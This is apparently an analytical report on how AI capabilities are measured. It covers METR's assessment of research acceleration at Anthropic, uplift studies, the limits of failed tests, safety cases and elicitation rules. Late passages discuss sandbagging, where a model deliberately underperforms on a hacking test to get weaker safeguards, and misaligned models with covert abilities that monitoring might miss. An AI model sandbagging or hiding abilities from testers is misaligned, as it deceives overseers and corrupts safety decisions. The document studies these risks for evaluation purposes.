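For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR examined how much the company's models were speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic also gave METR data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, according to a list by METR quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR didn't use the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to.

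Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

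| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives about equally consistent with the data. METR says the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

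Mowshowitz points out that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Results from the newer internal models, which outsiders couldn't have known, make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. Taken literally, this means that if the pace had doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

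Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

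The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI's effect was not yet that large. According to Brinsa, its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the factor-of-two threshold.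 The method's public results range from 1.1 to 2.9, so it can't settle whether the true figure is slightly above or below 2.

#### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods, and AI has mainly sped up the work on methods. If methods used to provide half of the growth, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they provided two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

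Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that progress is proportional to the square root of each, so labour would have to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises this to perhaps 10 times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones.

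The result depends heavily on how much weight labour is assumed to have relative to computing power. If the two have equal weight, a 2.5-fold speed-up in methods implies about 6 times the labour. If labour has twice the weight, the figure is about 4, and if it has half the weight, about 16.

Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the average from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Kwa (2026), also at METR, inferred from an eightfold increase in code per day that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some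 of his colleagues disagree.

#### What inside access can reveal

An inside assessment can reveal abilities that no ordinary test covers, such as what a team of agents achieves over several weeks. This is because employees use the models with whatever budgets they think worthwhile. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen early signs of such contributions. But the method reveals only abilities that the company uses. For example, a model could be very good at attacking power grids without affecting the pace of research at Anthropic.

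In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced similar agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

### Records of real work

Companies can also count how often their agents complete the tasks employees give them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

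The two announcements are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail more than half of those that take an afternoon. A reader who saw only the September announcement could easily have expected a much higher success rate on the shorter tasks.

Naam uses these November figures and similar data from Google to argue that internal 80% horizons are 33 to 41 times shorter than benchmark extrapolations. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

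These ratios would fairly measure how wrong the benchmarks are only if both kinds of horizon measured the same thing. METR gives agents clear instructions and removes faulty tasks, while employees hand over whatever they need done, and some of their requests may depend on knowledge the agent doesn't have. Small token budgets probably don't explain the gap, since Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

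OpenAI's figures can be used to roughly compare its internal horizon with METR's. Suppose the 80% horizon of about 12 minutes and the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks describe the same models and kinds of task, and that a typical task in that group takes 2 hours 50 minutes. A logistic curve through both points has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes, 11 times the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was about 10 times the 80% one. Success therefore falls off with task length at nearly the same rate in both settings, but it starts falling at much shorter tasks in OpenAI's internal work. This fits METR's suggestion that ordinary work might be harder by a constant factor, but doesn't show whether that factor stays the same as models improve.

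A fairly small share of impossible requests could account for much of the difference. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share, but if it were 15% at every length, agents would have succeeded on 94% of the possible 12-minute tasks and 54% of the possible longer ones. The 80% horizon for possible tasks would then be about 49 minutes, four times the reported figure.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of work. In Udinmwen's figures, agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference systems. If employees gave agents only these two kinds of work, and the share of checks fell from 60% to 40%, the overall success rate would drop from 57% to 47% without any change in the model.

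A manager deciding whether to let an agent handle an ordinary request unsupervised should look at the horizon from the internal figures. Someone estimating what a skilled attacker could do should give more weight to the horizon from the benchmarks, because an attacker can take the trouble to write clear instructions and set up the right tools.

### Timing people who use the model

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is to have some work with AI and others without it. METR tried this with experienced software developers and found that AI tools slowed them down by about 20% in early 2025. It started a larger experiment that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If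 those who benefit most from AI stay away, the experiment will underestimate AI's effect. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

METR's newer design avoids the first problem by giving everyone an AI model. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model.

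Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result covers only two models on one task and doesn't include a comparison with people working without AI. The speed-up could be quite different on a task without immediate feedback like the script's running time.

The 1.8 speed-up also leaves out part of any improvement in what people can achieve. Suppose participants with the older model make the script run twice as fast in eight hours, and those with the newer model reach that point in 4.4 hours. The speed-up is 1.8 whether the second group then gets stuck or goes on to make the script run ten times as fast. Comparing the final results as well would show the difference.

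This kind of test has a practical advantage on long tasks. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour, and estimates the cost at around $10,000 per model. Testing experts could cost ten times as much. One example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which would have taken a person an estimated 80 hours without AI in 2022. Completing 50 tasks of that length once each without AI would take 4,000 hours.

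The savings come from estimating the 80 hours instead of measuring them. If that estimate is off by a factor of four, as METR's estimates sometimes are, a person who finishes in an hour could be working anywhere from 20 to 320 times as fast as someone without AI. The error doesn't affect a comparison of two models on the same task, because that comparison doesn't depend on how long a person would need alone. But differences between participants can affect it. Someone who already knows how to speed up training scripts may finish sooner with the weaker model than a beginner does with the stronger one, so each group needs enough people for such differences to average out.

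## What a test that stopped early can prove, and what public claims rest on it

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of security flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When Google's Project Naptime gave it a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* to argue that tests can show the least a model can do but never the most.

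### Why successes and failures count differently

A success proves that the model has a way to do the task, and anyone with the same model and tools can use it again. A failure rules out much less, because the next user can change the conditions or train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can pick up missing skills from what it reads during a task. An agent that does badly at every part of a cyberattack in a test might do better with a good manual in its context window.

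If a model fails n independent attempts at a task, we can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 45% after 5 failures, 5% after 60 and 1% after 300. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts per task under each feedback condition, so a model that failed all five might still succeed almost half the time. Even 300 failures with 2.5 million tokens each are weak evidence of how the model would do with 25 million.

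Success rates don't carry over perfectly either. A model that correctly answers 60% of a sample of questions from a standard cybersecurity set should get about 60% of the rest right, but an attacker's problems don't come from that set. Barnett and Thiergart think a model could perform much better in the real world than in a test, because the test tasks may be too narrow or the real setting may allow an approach the testers never tried.

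### What it means for a model to be capable

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it tried. "Trying" is an odd word to use of a program, and their main contribution is to give it a meaning that researchers can apply to language models.

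The condition about trying excludes some failures. A model that refuses a request, or misreads an ambiguous instruction and does something else, hasn't shown that it would fail at the task itself. Success must also be reliable, so guessing a four-digit code correctly once doesn't count as being able to crack four-digit codes.

One success proves only that success is possible, not that the model has the capability by this definition. That possibility may be all that matters to an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

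*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) expresses a similar distinction in probabilities. Let P(q) be the chance that a model solves task q within a given compute budget. A task is out of reach if P(q) is at most ε, a threshold close to zero, and within the model's capability if P(q) is at least δ, the threshold for reliable success. If δ is 80%, a task that an agent solves in 20% of its runs is in neither category. One verified success is good evidence that a task isn't out of reach, but very weak evidence that the model can do it reliably.

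That definition includes the budget, so a larger budget can move a task from one group to another without any change to the model. Harding and Sharadin's short version also needs to specify the time and tools allowed, because whether a model would succeed if it tried depends on both.

Failing a single question is also weak evidence that a model lacks a skill. The model may have made a random slip, the wording may have been unclear, or the grading program may have misread a correct answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, called capability slices.

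### How much a failure can still tell

When a test fails to find a capability, the strength of the evidence that the model lacks it depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if it was there. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore too sweeping when they write that such a result doesn't, on its own, provide strong evidence.

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to lack a necessary skill or to need only more tokens. The tester raises the token budget tenfold and the score stays flat. If a model that only needs more tokens would improve nine times out of ten, and a model without the skill never would, the probability that the skill is missing rises from 50% to 91%. A second flat result, at a hundred times the original budget, would raise it to 99% if the same odds applied again. They may not, because both results could have the same cause, such as a scaffold that loses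 the agent's notes whenever it compacts the context. McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn caps, timeouts and poor handling of a full context window can all produce a plateau. After one flat result, trying a different scaffold is often more informative than raising the budget again.

The figure of nine in ten is also hard to obtain. METR's proposed check with password-locked models, which show an ability only when given a password, could provide a figure of this kind. If a test procedure recovers the hidden ability in only half of these models, its failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

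Many decisions don't depend on the most a model could ever do. A hospital that will spend at most a dollar on each question needs to know what the model does for a dollar. Even for misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers only have to find what attackers could get out of the model. Testers can have an advantage over attackers because they can use a version without safety training and train it for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because attackers can then do the same. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outdo amateurs but aren't confident that testers could match a state, whose abilities are secret.

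A "realistic budget" also depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the left end of a capability curve shows what people with few resources could do, and the right end shows what a well-funded group could do. As prices fall, people with few resources keep moving towards the right.

Every test result depends on the test conditions, including successes. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% with Project Naptime's scaffold and 5% with the original one. An upper limit on a model's success rate can therefore be sound if it includes the conditions. If a model fails all sixty attempts with a particular scaffold and 10 million tokens, we can conclude that it succeeds less than about 5% of the time under those conditions. Most mistakes come from shortening this to "the model can't do it".

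A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could recognise a test of hacking skills and do badly so that its developer applies weaker safeguards. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, such a model didn't try, so its failure is no evidence about its ability. Training the model on good solutions might bring out the hidden skill, but Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply such solutions for abilities that no human has. They consider this a bigger problem for models acting on their own than for human misuse, because a misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with those of its developers) might use abilities that no tester had found.

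### "It can"

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting every step into a form a computer can check. If the check succeeds, the model can certainly do this with whatever tools and help it had, no matter how many attempts failed first.

The number of failed attempts matters for a broader claim, such as that the model can formalise any proof of similar length. Anthropic also reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. This suggests the model is much more reliable if engineers asked for three designs than if they asked for fifty.

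A success also depends on both the model and the scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo reached 100% with Project Naptime's scaffold, but someone using it through an ordinary chat window might have got a much lower score.

### "It cannot": the case of *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which makes the best-known recent claim about what models can't do. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy versions. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds scored zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The researchers called this a complete collapse in accuracy and concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

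One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. The models had to write out every move without tools and within a limit of 64,000 tokens.

In a short reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen argued that solutions to the largest puzzles didn't fit within the 64,000-token limit. At about ten tokens per move, the limit allows 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191). If a model works through all the moves in its reasoning before listing them in its answer, it needs twice as many tokens and can't get beyond 11 disks. Some models wrote that the pattern continued and that they would stop there to save space.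 When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens.

His other objection was about a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Apple's test included such cases and counted them as failures.

These objections explain only some of the failures. Lawsen wrote the reply partly as a joke, with help from Claude, and later acknowledged mistakes in it. The models Apple tested had collapsed by 10 disks, where the list of moves fits easily within the token limit. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Apple tested whether models could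 carry out a program's steps without a mistake, which is different from knowing a famous program. Giving the models the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment. When they removed the unsolvable river puzzles, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs. But models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks (255 moves), even when they could work through the solution a few steps at a time, so the token limit wasn't the only cause of those failures.

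Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model released before Apple's paper. They gave it the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and had several copies vote on each move. The model on its own may well have had the weakness that Apple described, but the scaffold made up for it.

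Apple's experiment supports the narrower claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long sequences of moves in a single answer without tools. This was useful to anyone who used them that way, but it was poor evidence for a general limit on reasoning, because the test combined at least three causes of failure: mistakes by the model, a cap on its output and, in one puzzle, instances with no solution. A tester could have separated them by reporting how many runs ended at the token limit and by checking first that every instance could be solved.

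### "A is better than B"

If model A scores 50% with a budget of $1 per task and 55% with $10, while model B scores 40% and 65%, then A is better at $1 and B is better at $10. The leading model also changed with the budget on *Infrathon*.

An equal budget can also mean equal tokens, equal cost or equal running time. In November, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, so $100 buys 2.5 million. A rival at half the price could produce 5 million for the same money. Comparing the two at equal token counts doesn't account for the lower price, and the result at equal cost can change after a price cut. Someone with a deadline would want to compare them at equal running times.

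Chance also affects scores. If two models each attempt the same 100 tasks once and both score around 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so a 5-point lead is no reason to prefer one of them. Comparing results task by task can narrow the uncertainty, because both models tend to solve the easy tasks.

Scores from different publications are the least comparable. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each of their main benchmarks and much larger budgets than usual, and they warn against comparing their scores with other published results. Comparisons within their study are sound because every model had the same tasks, scaffold and caps. But a shared scaffold can suit one company's models better than another's, so it may not have brought out each model's best performance. If each company used its own scaffold, the scores would also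 reflect differences in the companies' engineering.

### "Progress doubles every so many months"

A growth rate needs at least two measurements, and each may understate what the model can do. Even if every point on a chart is a lower bound, the growth rate may not be, though people sometimes assume it is.

Let H be a model's time horizon with ideal elicitation and u the fraction of it that a test captures. The measured horizon is uH. Between an older model 1 and a newer model 2,

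measured doublings = log2(H2/H1) + log2(u2/u1).

Suppose the true horizon rises from 4 hours to 16 over a year, doubling every six months. If the test captured half of the older model's horizon but a quarter of the newer one's, the measured horizon would rise from 2 hours to 4, and the doubling time would appear to be a year. This can happen when a token cap stays the same while models get better at long tasks. If instead the test captured a quarter of the older model's horizon and half of the newer one's, the measured horizon would rise from 1 hour to 8 and appear to double every four months. This can happen when testers improve their scaffold but don't retest old models.

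Measured growth rates are correct even without ideal elicitation, as long as u stays constant. A fixed token budget doesn't keep u constant, as UK AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens showed. Plotting the trend at several budgets at least shows how much the measured growth rate depends on the budget.

Extending a trend to future models also assumes that the trend will continue. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of current models can't reliably predict the abilities of future ones, partly because a breakthrough in training or elicitation could cause a jump. They are right that no test can rule this out, but a trend that has held across many model releases still gives a better forecast than a guess. The more serious risk is relying on the trend for a decision that would be disastrous if the next model far exceeded it.

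### When a safety decision needs a ceiling

Developers often justify releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument that the model won't cause serious harm. Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises common in these arguments. One is that a model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that testers will see weaker versions of a dangerous ability first, as a warning. The first premise is an "it cannot" claim, so it is hard to establish for the same reasons as other such claims.

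Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much can depend on such a test. One section covers the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes with catastrophic results. Its argument begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do much harm without anyone noticing. The first limitation the section lists is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

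In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

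Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly lightweight review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new tests. One of the models the report covers is Mythos 5. METR had tried to find the upper limit of that model's abilities in June and failed. In those tests, Mythos 5 had shown weaknesses, including poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. Those weaknesses and the earlier trend made it reasonable to believe that the model's abilities were limited, but this was a judgement that the June tests alone couldn't have supported.

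An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also goes out of date sooner than an argument based on safeguards. Monitoring that would catch a harmful action may still catch it after the model improves modestly, but every improvement weakens the argument that the model isn't good enough to cause a disaster. By the time METR published its review on October 20, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

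Readers outside the two organisations can check only part of this reasoning. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. For its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Such disclosure lets readers judge how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust, though they still can't check the hidden evidence. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

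Earlier in the year, the evidence for a ceiling had been even weaker. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk of a disaster from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Their opinions were evidence, since they worked with the model every day, but nobody had measured how well such staff predict what a model can't do.

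#### A biology threshold for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's two biology thresholds are more specific. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines the lower one, CB-1, as the point where a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing new weapons. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In November, it came to the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2.

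Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on demanding research problems in two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as reporting that graders estimated the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

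Sixteen hours is two working days, so if people used all their time, an estimate of 15 days means the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. But CB-2 isn't about speed. The best-rated report came from a team of phage experts, which suggests that expertise still helped, and a low feasibility score is evidence that the model can't replace it.

The exercise also stopped early. It lasted two days, while a group trying to develop a weapon could spend months and show its plans to the model repeatedly. Participants reported significant problems with the software around the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that these didn't necessarily reflect the model's ability. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, testers should fix such failures before drawing conclusions. The feasibility scores therefore show what people achieved in that time with imperfect tools, and it takes judgement to conclude from them that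 "the model can't replace an expert".

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and thinks there is only a small chance that this modest improvement crossed the threshold. But he objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed the decision, and he doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The first problem is easier to solve, because Anthropic could announce before the next exercise that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 from a team without experts would count as crossing CB-2 unless Anthropic could show otherwise.

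His second doubt matches Barnett and Thiergart's criticism of warning signs. Developers expect weaker abilities to appear first, leaving enough time to add safeguards before the dangerous ones follow. That expectation can fail if the gap is shorter than the interval between tests, or if both arrive together, for instance because a better scaffold fixes the one weakness that had been holding back all of them. In the biology exercise, poor judgement about which details mattered seems to have been such a weakness.

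Cotra (2026) argues more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, so auditors have little to verify. The disagreement between METR and Anthropic over the early warning threshold for automated research is a good example, because both had much of the same data.

### What laws and company policies require

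The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed public rules on elicitation. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model during tests. The Code mentions fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting the scaffold, the tools and the compute available during the test.

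The Code requires testers to match, at a minimum, the elicitation that relevant misusers could realistically manage and the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users will probably have. It also calls for enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum testing period for most kinds of risk, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, though Anthropic's own staff could start sooner. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for under-elicitation and improvements after the test.

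OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly aims for tests that approximate everything the relevant attacker could get out of the model, using the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI also accepts Barnett and Thiergart's main point and regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's couldn't get sufficiently useful results. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards, and to consider what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting would add. By August 2026, Anthropic had changed the policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Google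 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also calls for suitable scaffolding in tests and for alerts that go off before a model reaches a critical level.

All of these texts define the ceiling by what a realistic attacker or user could achieve. This is a sensible answer to the objection that nobody can test everything, but none of the texts gives a number for the ceiling. A company concerned about amateurs and a regulator concerned about a hostile state could therefore cite the same wording to justify very different budgets. Requiring "state-of-the-art" elicitation doesn't set a budget either, since a state-of-the-art scaffold can still have a small token budget.

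### What a sound claim states

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of compute and treating the rules of the test as part of the result. For a single result, an invented example shows how much fits into a few lines:

In tests from November 3 to 7, 2026, model M solved 31 of 50 tasks in at least one of three attempts and 18 in all three. Each attempt used the ReAct scaffold and had a limit of 20 million tokens. The agent could submit one answer and wasn't told whether it was right. The token limit stopped 40 of the 150 attempts. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 million tokens had added 4 points to the average score.

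Readers interested in what is possible can use the figure of 31, and those who need reliable results can use 18. The agent had one submission and no feedback, so it didn't reach its score by guessing repeatedly. From the date, readers can work out which version of the model and which tools the testers could have used, and how many newer models have appeared since.

The last two sentences matter most for a claim about what the model can't do. Forty attempts were still under way at the limit, and the score was rising by about 13 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so this test doesn't show that the 19 unsolved tasks are beyond the model. The 19 failures would be much better evidence of that if the limit had stopped only two attempts and the last doubling of tokens had added nothing, especially if a second scaffold had given the same result.

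A company that makes a safety claim should also identify the attacker or accident its testers had in mind, the largest budget they considered realistic, and the result that would have changed the decision. If it has withheld evidence, it should say which conclusions depend on that evidence. It could publish all of this without revealing how it trains its models or giving attackers useful instructions.
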